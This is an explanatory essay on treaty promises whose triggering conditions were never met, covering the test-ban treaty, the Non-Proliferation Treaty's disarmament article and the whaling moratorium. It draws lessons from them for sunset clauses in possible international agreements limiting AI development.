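# Treaty provisions whose triggering conditions were never satisfied, and what they imply for AI sunset clauses

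## What a conditional treaty promise is

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 agreement to end all nuclear test explosions, binds no state until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. By July 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), an announcement from the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring stations.

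A conditional treaty promise is a commitment between states that takes effect, or ends, only after a specified event, called the trigger. The trigger may be a set of ratifications, a scientific finding or a step by the other side. Such conditions are routine in treaties, but a few have gone unmet for decades, and the reasons matter to anyone drafting a similar promise now. Most proposals for international limits on AI development envisage the limits eventually ending (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but few authors have worked out how that would happen.

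### From signature to entry into force

A state joins a large treaty in steps, beginning when its representative signs the text. Where the treaty also requires ratification, the signature expresses a willingness to continue the process but does not commit the state to the treaty's terms, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Ratification comes later and is the state's formal consent to be bound. A United Nations handbook on the closing articles of treaties explains that the interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty will need.

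A treaty binds its parties from the moment it enters into force, which can be long after a given state has ratified it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on how states make and leave treaties. It calls a state that has consented to be bound a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force, and a "party" once the treaty is in force for it. The test ban has 179 contracting states but no parties, because it has not entered into force.

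Article 24 of the convention lets negotiators choose how their treaty enters into force. If they don't choose, it enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented. According to the United Nations handbook, drafters of modern multilateral treaties seldom rely on this default. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* says they commonly require a set number of ratifications instead, and sometimes require that certain kinds of state be among them. The test ban has a much stricter condition. It enters into force 180 days after every Annex 2 state has signed and ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026).

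A single government can block a trigger that names it, but not one that requires only a certain number of states. Under the 1984 Convention against Torture, the procedures for hearing complaints start once any five parties have accepted them. *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, by the law professor Koplow (2017), describes the list of 44 states in Annex 2 as giving each of them a veto power. A holdout is a state that has not taken an action the trigger requires of it. A treaty that requires only a certain number of parties can still be slow to enter into force. The Vienna Convention took more than ten years, and a companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the United Nations issued its guide in 1999.

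### Four kinds of promise

A condition for entry into force suspends the whole treaty, including most of the provisions for changing it. Koplow points out that the test ban treaty's amendment procedure does not work until the treaty is in force. States therefore cannot use it to remove the condition that blocks entry into force. They would need a second agreement alongside the first, as Koplow proposes.

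An obligation to negotiate with no deadline works differently from a conditional promise. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The treaty is in force and the obligation binds now, without any trigger, but there is no date after which anyone could declare performance overdue.

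In a staged exchange, the two sides take turns, and each step is due only once the previous one is complete. For example, one government freezes a programme, the other then delivers equipment, and the first then admits inspectors. The reactors promised to North Korea were part of such an exchange. Because each step both fulfils a promise and triggers the next obligation, a dispute over whether one step is complete delays all the later ones. Each side can then say, sometimes sincerely, that it is waiting for the other.

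A sunset clause ends a restriction, either on a date or when a condition, called a lift condition, is met. Finke prefers "relaxation condition" and keeps "termination condition" for one that ends a whole agreement. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 used dates. The whaling moratorium, which states adopted in 1982, is harder to classify because it set a date for a review, and a review can end without a decision to lift anything.

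Sunset clauses with dates have plenty of precedent. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year term, with an option to extend it by five years. Clauses that end a whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose are much harder to find. Finke reviewed nine arms control and environmental agreements and found none that specified criteria for its own complete termination. The sample is small, was chosen for its similarity to a possible AI agreement, and provides little evidence about conditions for lifting a single restriction within a treaty. But it suggests that drafters of an AI agreement with a termination condition would have few models to copy.

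### Four questions

How a conditional promise will behave depends largely on the answers to four questions.

- Who must act? A trigger may need one government, any five, a three-quarters majority or 44 named states. The more actors whose separate consent it needs, the more potential holdouts there are.
- What must happen? Depositing a document is an event that anyone can observe. "Adequate safety" or "satisfactory progress" is a judgement, and two governments can look at the same facts and disagree.
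- Who certifies it? The certifier is the person or body that decides whether the condition has been met. For ratifications this is a clerical job: a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, receives the documents and works out the date of entry into force. Where the condition calls for judgement, the choice of certifier may matter more than the wording, particularly if the certifier is a committee of the same governments that disagree.
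- What is the default? This is what happens if nobody decides anything.

A conditional promise has a default, which is what happens if the condition is never met. If an entry-into-force condition goes unmet, the treaty does not take effect, so states that dislike it need only do nothing. If a condition for lifting a restriction goes unmet, the restriction stays, so inaction favours those who want it. A fixed end date has the opposite effect, because the restriction lapses unless somebody secures an extension. Drafters can also combine a condition with a backstop date, on which the promise takes effect even if the condition has not been met.

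### Conduct and result

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which commits a state to behave in a certain way, from an obligation of result, which commits it to bring something about. For example, a surgeon owes the patient competent treatment but not a recovery, whereas a builder who has promised a house must deliver one.

The distinction changes what a complaining state has to prove. A government with an obligation of conduct can comply for fifty years while nothing changes, as long as it has really tried, so its critics have to show from its record that it was idle or acted in bad faith. If the obligation is one of result, they can prove most of their case by showing that the result is absent. The test ban's first article is a very clear example of an obligation of result, because each party undertakes not to carry out any nuclear explosion, and a single explosion would be enough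 to show a breach. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the article under the label "not in force". The duty in Article VI to "pursue negotiations in good faith" seems at first to be purely one of conduct, but the negotiations have a stated subject, and governments have argued about how much that adds.

Signing a treaty does not oblige a state to ratify it, or even to try. A government that signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 has not broken it by leaving it unratified since.

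### What the Vienna Convention adds

The convention's rules fill some of the gaps that a stalled condition leaves. They apply directly only to treaties that states concluded after the convention entered into force for them, in January 1980 at the earliest, so they do not directly govern the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the convention largely codified existing custom, as the United Nations guide explains, and customary rules bind states independently of it.

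Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified owes the same duty while entry into force is pending, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". The article does not define undue delay, but thirty years would seem to qualify. If so, a state that has only signed could remain under the duty longer than one that has ratified, because the time limit appears only in the clause about states that have ratified.

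For a test ban, the duty probably forbids a signatory from testing, because the treaty exists to stop tests. But the duty is a weak substitute for the treaty, since it brings no inspections and a government can end it by announcing that it will not join. It also does not bind India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have never signed, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports.

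Article 25 permits provisional application, which means carrying out all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The treaty itself may provide for this, or the negotiating states may agree to it in some other way. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines let each state opt in by declaring, when it ratified, that it would observe the central prohibition at once. A 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining instead applied provisionally to every state that had consented to its adoption, unless the state opted out by giving notice. Koplow notes that parts of the test ban already operate provisionally, but the legal prohibition on testing does not. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

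Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can withdraw, as the treaty's terms provide or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no such terms, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the withdrawing party must give at least twelve months' notice. A restriction with no sunset or exit clause may therefore last until every party agrees to end it. Many arms control treaties avoid this by letting a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" jeopardise its supreme interests. The test ban treaty allows this with six months' notice.

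Article 62 allows a party to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but its requirements are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But writers on such agreements, including Finke, already foresee that possibility, which makes the first requirement hard to meet.

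None of these articles sets a deadline for a trigger. A condition that nobody meets simply stays open.

### When a party causes the failure

Many national systems of contract law bar a party from benefiting when it causes a condition to fail. For example, if a buyer must pay once a surveyor approves a building, and the buyer locks the surveyor out, a court may treat the approval as given.

International law has adopted this principle only in part. Under Article 61 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot escape a treaty by claiming that performance has become impossible if its own breach made it so. Article 62 contains the same bar for changed circumstances. Both rules require a breach, and they only stop a state from getting out of a treaty. They do not allow anyone to treat an unmet condition as met.

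A dispute from 1950 shows how much that leaves open. The peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania sent disputes to commissions of three, with one member from each side and a third chosen jointly. If the two sides could not agree on the third, the UN Secretary-General could appoint one. The three governments declined to name their own members. In March, the International Court of Justice found by eleven votes to three that they had to do so, in its *Advisory Opinion Concerning the Interpretation of Peace Treaties* (1950). The governments still named nobody. In July, the Court concluded in its *Advisory Opinion of 18 July 1950 (second phase)* (1950) that the Secretary-General's power did not extend to this case, because the treaties provided for a failure to agree on the third member, not for one side's refusal to appoint its own.

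The three governments were therefore in breach, yet their breach still prevented the commissions from being formed. A clause letting the Secretary-General fill any empty seat would have solved this, but the judges would not read one into the text. A holdout from the test ban is in an even stronger position, because it has no duty to ratify and so commits no breach by refusing. The principle applies more readily when a party owes some act of cooperation, such as admitting inspectors or attending a review. Even then, the 1950 opinion is a reason to state in the agreement what happens if a party refuses.

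### Treaties and political agreements

Most of this law applies only to treaties, and some of these promises were made outside treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban are treaties, although only the first is in force. The whaling moratorium is in the schedule of binding rules attached to the 1946 whaling convention, which is also a treaty. The 1994 deal with North Korea and the 2015 deal with Iran were political agreements, which were not binding as treaties.

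Whether a document is a treaty or a political agreement depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. According to the United Nations guide, this intention can be hard to establish. A government that wants to leave a treaty needs an exit clause, the consent of the other parties or one of the convention's narrow grounds. It can abandon a political agreement without any of these, and without giving twelve months' notice under Article 56.

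## 1968 to 2026: the disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, while the others promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, the non-nuclear-weapon states keep a right to civilian nuclear technology, and under Article VI every party undertakes to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

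A non-nuclear state's promise is an obligation of result that applies from the day it joins and that inspectors can check, whereas the disarmament promise has no set date and no inspectors. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015), a Chatham House study of the negotiations, traces this imbalance to two political facts. Letting five states keep weapons that everyone else must renounce is unjust, but for most countries, most of the time, the spread of nuclear weapons would be much worse. Non-nuclear states therefore needed some commitment to disarmament before they could sign, but few were willing to lose the treaty over how that commitment was worded.

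### How specific measures fell out of the text

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, did most of the drafting. India, Sweden and others wanted non-nuclear states to renounce nuclear weapons only if the nuclear powers agreed to particular measures at the same time. According to Harries, these included a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the production of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs) and cuts to the US and Soviet arsenals. The United Arab Republic (Egypt) and Burma asked for an article making certain steps compulsory.

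The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom refused. Ford (2007) reconstructed their reasons from the record in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, while serving as US special representative for nuclear non-proliferation. Washington and Moscow argued that formally linking disarmament to non-proliferation would endanger both. In 1965 the Soviet ambassador warned against making a treaty "dependent on the solution of a whole series of other complex problems". US diplomats had said in 1962 that no nuclear power would give up its deterrent without confidence that potential aggressors were disarming too.

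The first joint US-Soviet draft, of August 1967, had no disarmament article. Its preamble had the parties "declare their intention" to end the arms race, according to a United Nations account of that year's work. The US government hoped to add nothing further on disarmament. *Current NPT Issues*, a secret memorandum from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to the Secretary of State in September 1967, said that a binding article would inevitably raise the question of verification and would be "non-negotiable". It suggested that review conferences could examine the aims in the preamble instead.

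Four months later the same government co-sponsored a draft with a binding disarmament article, the core of which came from Mexico. On 19 September 1967 the Mexican ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, told the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament that demanding specific measures in the immediate future would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of a treaty, according to its *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967). He argued that the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude agreements with one another but could promise to try. That promise would be an "imperfect obligation", since no sanctions would back it, but still more than a statement of intention.

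The superpowers took Mexico's phrase about negotiating in good faith and left out most of what surrounded it.

| | Mexico's draft, September 1967 | Article VI, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Each nuclear-weapon state | Each party |
| Pace | "with all speed and perseverance" | "at an early date", for the arms race only |
| Aim of the talks | "to arrive at further agreements" | "effective measures" |
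| Measures named | A ban on all tests, an end to weapons production, destruction of stockpiles, elimination of the weapons and their delivery vehicles | An end to the nuclear arms race, and nuclear disarmament |
| General disarmament | Reach agreement on a treaty | Negotiate on a treaty |

Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, went through these losses on 8 February 1968. The Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968) shows her accepting that the law could hardly oblige states to reach agreements. She thought naming specific measures might even be counterproductive, because an agreement on something else could become possible sooner. Sweden proposed only that the article include the words "at an early date" and put "nuclear" before "disarmament". The committee included both changes in the final text, which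 it settled on 11 March.

India held out to the end. In a note in *NPT and Security Assurances*, Husain, an Indian ambassador, conceded that disarmament measures as such were difficult to justify in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but insisted that the treaty should express a sense of urgency. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968, by 95 votes to four, India was among 21 states that abstained. *NPT@50*, from IDSA, a New Delhi defence institute, lists India's objections, including the lack of any time limit for ending the build-up of existing arsenals. India also used Castañeda's phrase against the treaty, calling the disarmament undertaking an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". According to Harries, India was by then moving towards a weapon itself, so its complaint about the text was probably not its only reason for staying out.

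The drafters seem to have left Article VI vague deliberately. They considered specific measures, but most of the states that wanted those measures knowingly gave them up because the alternative was no treaty.

### The article phrase by phrase

The duty falls on "each of the Parties", so it binds Fiji as well as Russia. Ford argues that if failure to deliver disarmament puts the United States in breach, it puts most of the treaty's members in breach too, because few governments have ever tried to negotiate general disarmament. The wording gives this argument some support, but the superpowers chose that wording to replace Mexico's "each nuclear-weapon State", and states without nuclear weapons have none to offer in such a negotiation.

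Each party must "pursue negotiations in good faith". Governments and lawyers have argued about this phrase more than about any other part of the article.

The negotiations must concern "effective measures", a looser term than "agreements" or "treaties". Ford reads it as allowing unilateral or informal steps, and argues that it would be perverse to find a state in breach if it disarmed without negotiating. On this reading, a government can count cuts it made for its own reasons toward meeting the obligation.

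The measures must relate to "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date and to nuclear disarmament". The article's only timing phrase, "at an early date", applies to ending the arms race, not to nuclear disarmament.

The last item is a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", meaning the abolition of national armed forces and weapons beyond what a state needs to keep order at home. It matters because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's preamble refers to eliminating nuclear arsenals "pursuant to" such a treaty. From this, Ford concludes that the nuclear powers need not reach zero before general disarmament arrives. The preamble also expresses the hope that easing international tension will "facilitate" disarmament, and Ford treats that easing as a precondition. On that reading, Article VI contains an unwritten trigger. Disarmament is due once tensions have eased enough, and each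 nuclear power judges for itself whether they have.

Castañeda had objected in 1967 that the same wording made every nuclear measure conditional on a general disarmament treaty, and Mexico's proposed article listed the nuclear measures separately to avoid this. The final Article VI also separates the two, with nuclear disarmament under "effective measures" and general disarmament in its own clause. The binding text therefore does not make nuclear disarmament conditional on general disarmament, although a government can still cite the preamble to argue otherwise.

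### Reviews every five years and a decision after 25

Non-nuclear states obtained two procedural concessions, the weaker of which was the review conference. A 1967 briefing that Harries found in the archives shows British officials preparing to tell the West Germans that reviews would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Myrdal asked the committee what was supposed to happen if a review was unsatisfactory. Sweden itself suggested that parties might treat blatant disregard of the disarmament aims as an "extraordinary event", the treaty's ground for withdrawal. Mexico held a similar view, according to the US agency's memorandum. The nuclear powers did not accept it, and review conferences received no power to order or penalise anything. A dissatisfied state can refuse to join a consensus on the final document, but this puts little pressure on the nuclear powers.

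The stronger concession was a limit on how long the treaty would last. Washington wanted a permanent treaty. Italy proposed 15 years, and the West German chancellor wanted an initial period of 10 to 20 years, after which a state could leave more easily. US officials told both governments that Moscow was unlikely to accept less than 20 to 25 years. Article X called for a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods.

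Disarmament was only part of the motive for the 25-year limit. In its memorandum, the agency attributed Italy's resistance to worry about its long-term security if it gave up nuclear weapons forever, and to its formal inferiority to France. The agency thought Japan wanted to keep a nuclear option open. The limit also gave every non-nuclear state some leverage, because its renunciation would come up for renewal once, and the nuclear powers would then need votes. Harries describes the term as a political pressure valve that made the sacrifice look at least somewhat conditional.

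### The 1995 extension and its price

The parties met in New York in April and May 1995. Canada's draft resolution for indefinite extension had more than a hundred sponsors, already a majority. Indonesia and other non-aligned states instead proposed rolling 25-year periods, which would have preserved the leverage. They lacked the votes, but the nuclear powers wanted to avoid a divisive ballot on the treaty's future. South Africa, which had dismantled its own small arsenal a few years earlier, proposed a set of principles to accompany the extension. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, assembled a package that the parties adopted without a vote.

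The package made the treaty permanent, strengthened the review process, and included a document on principles and objectives with three disarmament items. Negotiators were to complete a comprehensive test ban treaty no later than 1996. Talks to ban the production of fissile material for weapons were to begin immediately and conclude soon. The nuclear-weapon states were to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their weapons globally. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom also sponsored a separate resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Arab governments had insisted on the resolution because they were about to renounce nuclear weapons permanently while Israel remained outside the treaty.

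Only the test ban had a deadline, and the negotiators met it. But the deadline covered only the completion of negotiations, and the resulting treaty still needs nine ratifications to enter into force. This matters because, as Koplow points out, a permanent test ban is what diplomats most often cite as the return for the 186 non-nuclear parties' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

The fissile material talks have not started. In March 2026, twelve non-nuclear states including Japan, Germany and Mexico were still calling for them to begin "without delay or preconditions" in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026).

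In 2010, the parties followed up the Middle East resolution by agreeing that a conference on the zone would take place in 2012. The organisers postponed the conference and never held it. The UN General Assembly has convened annual meetings on the subject since 2019, but Israel and the United States have not attended.

The extension took effect at once, while everything the non-nuclear states received in return lay in the future. No clause in the package could undo the extension or reopen the question of the treaty's duration if the fissile material talks failed to start. Even the 1995 review ended without an agreed declaration, mainly because of opposing positions on nuclear disarmament, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group.

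Most of the non-nuclear states wanted the treaty to be permanent because it reassured them that their neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons, so they were not simply outwitted. Harries calls this security benefit inarguable, but adds that the extension turned an uneasy compromise into the foundation of a permanent regime. The states' leverage was also hard to use, because carrying out their threat would have endangered a treaty that most of them valued more than they valued the nuclear powers' performance under it.

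### Whether the duty is to conclude negotiations

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges divided sharply on that question but agreed unanimously that states must pursue "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. The Court reasoned that Article VI goes beyond a duty of conduct and obliges states "to achieve a precise result", which is nuclear disarmament in all its aspects.

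Successive US governments have read Article VI more narrowly, and Ford's article is the fullest defence of their position. Ford argues that advisory opinions do not bind states, and that the Court's passage on Article VI was an aside, possibly outside its powers, because nobody had asked it what the article means. Ford also argues that the drafters wrote firm duties elsewhere, such as the flat prohibitions in Articles I and II, so they could have written "pursue and conclude" had they meant it. The negotiating history also supports the narrower reading. Gerard Smith, one of the US negotiators, said afterwards that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

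Ford's last argument is that if the treaty required states to conclude an agreement, a government that had made honest offers for decades could be in breach because the other side refused to talk or demanded too much. Ford calls the Court's reading incoherent as a standard for judging any single state.

The drafting record supports Ford on the main point. The sponsor of the phrase told the committee that the nuclear powers could not undertake to conclude agreements, and the treaty omits the words in Mexico's draft about arriving at them. Ford also argues that "pursue" does not even mean "engage in", so a complete lack of negotiations need not put any particular state in breach. That is hard to reconcile with Castañeda's speech, which described a duty to "initiate and pursue" negotiations "in order to conclude such agreements". On this evidence, a nuclear power has to start talks and intend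 them to succeed, even though it does not have to reach an agreement.

Other writers think that such a close reading of the text misses its purpose. *The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008), a published reply, grants that many of Ford's arguments are sound if the article is analysed like a contract provision, but treats it politically, as part of the treaty's central bargain. The law professor Daniel Joyner holds that the treaty is itself a contract, with disarmament as one of three purposes of equal weight. A review for the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, accused Joyner of choosing facts selectively, although it agreed that the disarmament and civilian-energy articles were added once non-nuclear states joined the talks. The political reading explains why governments care so much about Article VI, but it gives a court very little to apply.

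In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not consent to it. India and Pakistan are not parties to the treaty, so the claim against them rested on the argument that the duty to negotiate had become customary law.

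In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without reaching the merits. The majority held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because its earlier public statements had not made the respondents aware that it was accusing them of a breach. The votes in the cases against India and Pakistan were nine to seven. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the Court's president cast the deciding vote. A separate suit against the United States failed in 2017, when a federal appeals court held that Article VI is not directly enforceable in US courts. No court has ruled on whether a nuclear-weapon state is complying with Article VI.

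### Attempts to make the promise measurable

No court was likely to settle what Article VI meant, so non-nuclear states used the review conferences to define progress. In 2000 the parties agreed by consensus on 13 "practical steps". The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate all their nuclear weapons, a plainer commitment than anything in Article VI. Other steps included bringing the test ban into force, holding talks on fissile material with the aim of finishing within five years, and bringing the START II arms reduction agreement into force while Washington and Moscow preserved their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

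Several of these steps failed quickly. The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002, START II never took effect, and five years passed without fissile material talks. The next review conference, in 2005, ended without a substantive outcome.

Ford argues that none of this was a breach, because the 13 steps were a political declaration in a conference report. The parties could have adopted them as an agreed interpretation of Article VI, which would have counted in interpreting the treaty under the Vienna Convention, but they did not say they were doing so. Ford accepts that following the steps is evidence of good faith and denies only that ignoring them proves bad faith. This seems legally correct. To make the steps binding, non-nuclear states needed the document to say that they were an agreed interpretation, and the nuclear powers would probably have refused.

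The 2010 conference adopted a longer list of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. Action 5 committed the nuclear-weapon states to speed up concrete progress and report back in 2014, and Action 21 encouraged them to agree on a standard reporting form. Reporting was a modest demand, since a government can report fully without having made any progress. Even so, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative was still asking in 2026 for a standard template and time for other states to question the reports. The initiative noted in its paper that the treaty has no specific mechanism to hold anyone accountable for disarmament.

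In July 2017, 122 non-nuclear states stopped waiting and voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force, an easy condition that was met in time for it to take effect in January 2021. Such a condition lets a treaty take effect without the holdouts, but it cannot bind them. In 2022 the parties set a timetable of the kind that Article VI lacks, deciding that a nuclear-armed state that joins must destroy its weapons within ten years. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the deadline does not apply to any country.

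### Whether the cuts count as performance

The nuclear-weapon states' best answer is that they have disarmed a great deal. Their arsenals grew for almost two decades after the treaty opened for signature. The US stockpile peaked at 32,500 weapons in 1967, by Ford's figures, but the Soviet stockpile kept rising. Koplow puts the two countries' combined total at more than 60,000 in 1986. By January 2026 it had fallen by more than four fifths, to about 10,460, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, based on the country figures in SIPRI (2026), the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

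Ford treats this as compliance with Article VI, arguing that if "effective measures" include unilateral and bilateral cuts, the United States and Russia have done more under the article than any of their critics. Anyone who predicted such reductions in the 1980s, Ford adds, might have seemed mad. *The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* adds that the article aimed primarily to end the arms race, and that the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty had accomplished this. The Acronym Institute recorded British diplomats citing even the conventions on chemical and biological weapons in defence of the United Kingdom's record.

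The cuts were real and made the world safer, but it is less clear that Article VI caused them. They followed the end of the cold war, and Washington and Moscow agreed the largest of them bilaterally, when each had its own reasons to want fewer weapons. The treaty's promise may have helped, for instance by giving officials who favoured cuts an argument to use at home, but the timing suggests that relations between the two powers mattered far more.

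The other difficulty is that the decline has nearly stopped. The world total fell from 12,241 warheads in January 2025 to 12,187 a year later. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that military stockpiles, the warheads available for use, rose by roughly 130 over the same period to about 9,745. The total fell only because Russia and the United States were still dismantling old warheads. SIPRI estimates that Russia added about 90 usable warheads, China about 20, and India and North Korea about 10 each.

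SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the total number of warheads will start rising in the coming years, as dismantlement slows and deployment speeds up. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces. The United Kingdom raised the ceiling on its stockpile in 2021, and in March 2026 the French president ordered an increase in France's. If past cuts count as performance of the disarmament promise, present increases should presumably count against it.

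### New START's expiry and the 2026 conference

The United States and Russia signed New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, in 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and had a ten-year term with one possible extension of up to five years. They used the extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Its fixed-date sunset clause worked as written, and the limits lapsed because the two governments had not agreed on a replacement.

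Kimball (2026) reports in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two largest nuclear arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. No nuclear-armed state is negotiating to limit or reduce its weapons. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, concludes that none of the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

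This is a problem even on Ford's reading, which requires only a sincere effort towards negotiations. Each government can point to an offer that another has turned down. Russia proposed that it and the United States respect New START's limits for another year while exploring a successor, and complains that Washington did not take this up. The United States has proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. China replies that the country with the largest arsenal is trying to shift its responsibility onto others, though by SIPRI's count Russia's arsenal is slightly larger than the US one. Kimball thinks the US offer is vague enough to be a formula for further inaction. An outsider can see that the five nuclear-weapon states together are not doing what they promised, but cannot easily show which of them is in breach.

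The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, after the previous two had ended without an agreed document. The United States blocked consensus in 2015 over the proposed Middle East conference, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the obstacle this time was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The US delegation insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

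Disagreements over disarmament did not directly cause any of these three failures. They had in earlier decades, and the Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* attributes the trouble at three of the first six conferences to them. The 2026 conference did not break down over disarmament partly because the nuclear-weapon states had already removed most of what they disliked. Flatoff and Kimball describe how all five, despite quarrelling about almost everything else, worked together to take out specific commitments.

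The text shrank from 13 pages to eight. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the organisation's account of the last day, lists the language that delegates dropped or weakened on the way. It included references to

- the urgency of nuclear disarmament,
- a successor to New START,
- no first use of nuclear weapons,
- moratoriums on producing fissile material,
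- criticism of states that modernise or expand their arsenals, and
- the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

The last of these goes back to 1995, when non-nuclear states feared that a permanent treaty would make the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent too. By 2026, the conference could not keep a sentence denying that the treaty had this effect.

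The final draft still mentioned Article VI, but it asked the five only for "constructive dialogue" to ease international tension, which "could facilitate future arms control discussions", and did not call on them to negotiate disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) pointed out that the treaty's own 1968 wording is stronger. The draft is also close to Ford's reading of the preamble, in which relations ease first and disarmament talks follow at some later point. The US delegate said that Washington had been ready to accept this version, so the non-nuclear states probably lost very little on disarmament because of the Iran dispute.

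The United States tried to delete the draft's language supporting the test ban, but the large majority of states that favour the ban kept the language in. The draft would also have set aside time at the next conference, due in 2031, for other governments to discuss the nuclear-weapon states' reports with those states in person. That arrangement was lost with the rest of the document.

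## 1982 to 2026: the whaling ban that was due for review by 1990

The ban on commercial whaling, unlike the disarmament article, had a deadline for review. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which member governments regulate whaling under the 1946 convention, voted to cut all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season and to reconsider them by 1990. The limits are still zero. Of the stalled promises, this one is closest in form to a restriction that comes with a commitment to review it once the science improves.

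Amending the Schedule, the binding rules attached to that convention, takes three quarters of the votes cast, while other decisions need only a simple majority, according to a European Commission paper on the EU's voting position. An amendment does not bind a government that formally objects to it in time. The 1982 proposal passed by 25 votes to seven, one more than it needed, with five abstentions.

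### The text of paragraph 10(e)

The ban is a single paragraph, 10(e), in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. It sets commercial catch limits for whales "from all stocks" at zero for the 1986 coastal and 1985/86 pelagic (open-sea) seasons "and thereafter". The Commission must keep the provision "under review, based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990, it must carry out a "comprehensive assessment" of how the zero limits have affected whale stocks. It must also "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits".

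The zero limit has no end date. The Commission had only to assess the stocks and consider new limits, and it could do both without changing anything. The provision sets no condition for lifting the limit, such as a stock size above which hunting could resume, and no consequence for a late review. Whaling governments still had some reason to expect higher limits. The wording implied that better science might allow limits above zero for certain stocks, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, an account on its former website.

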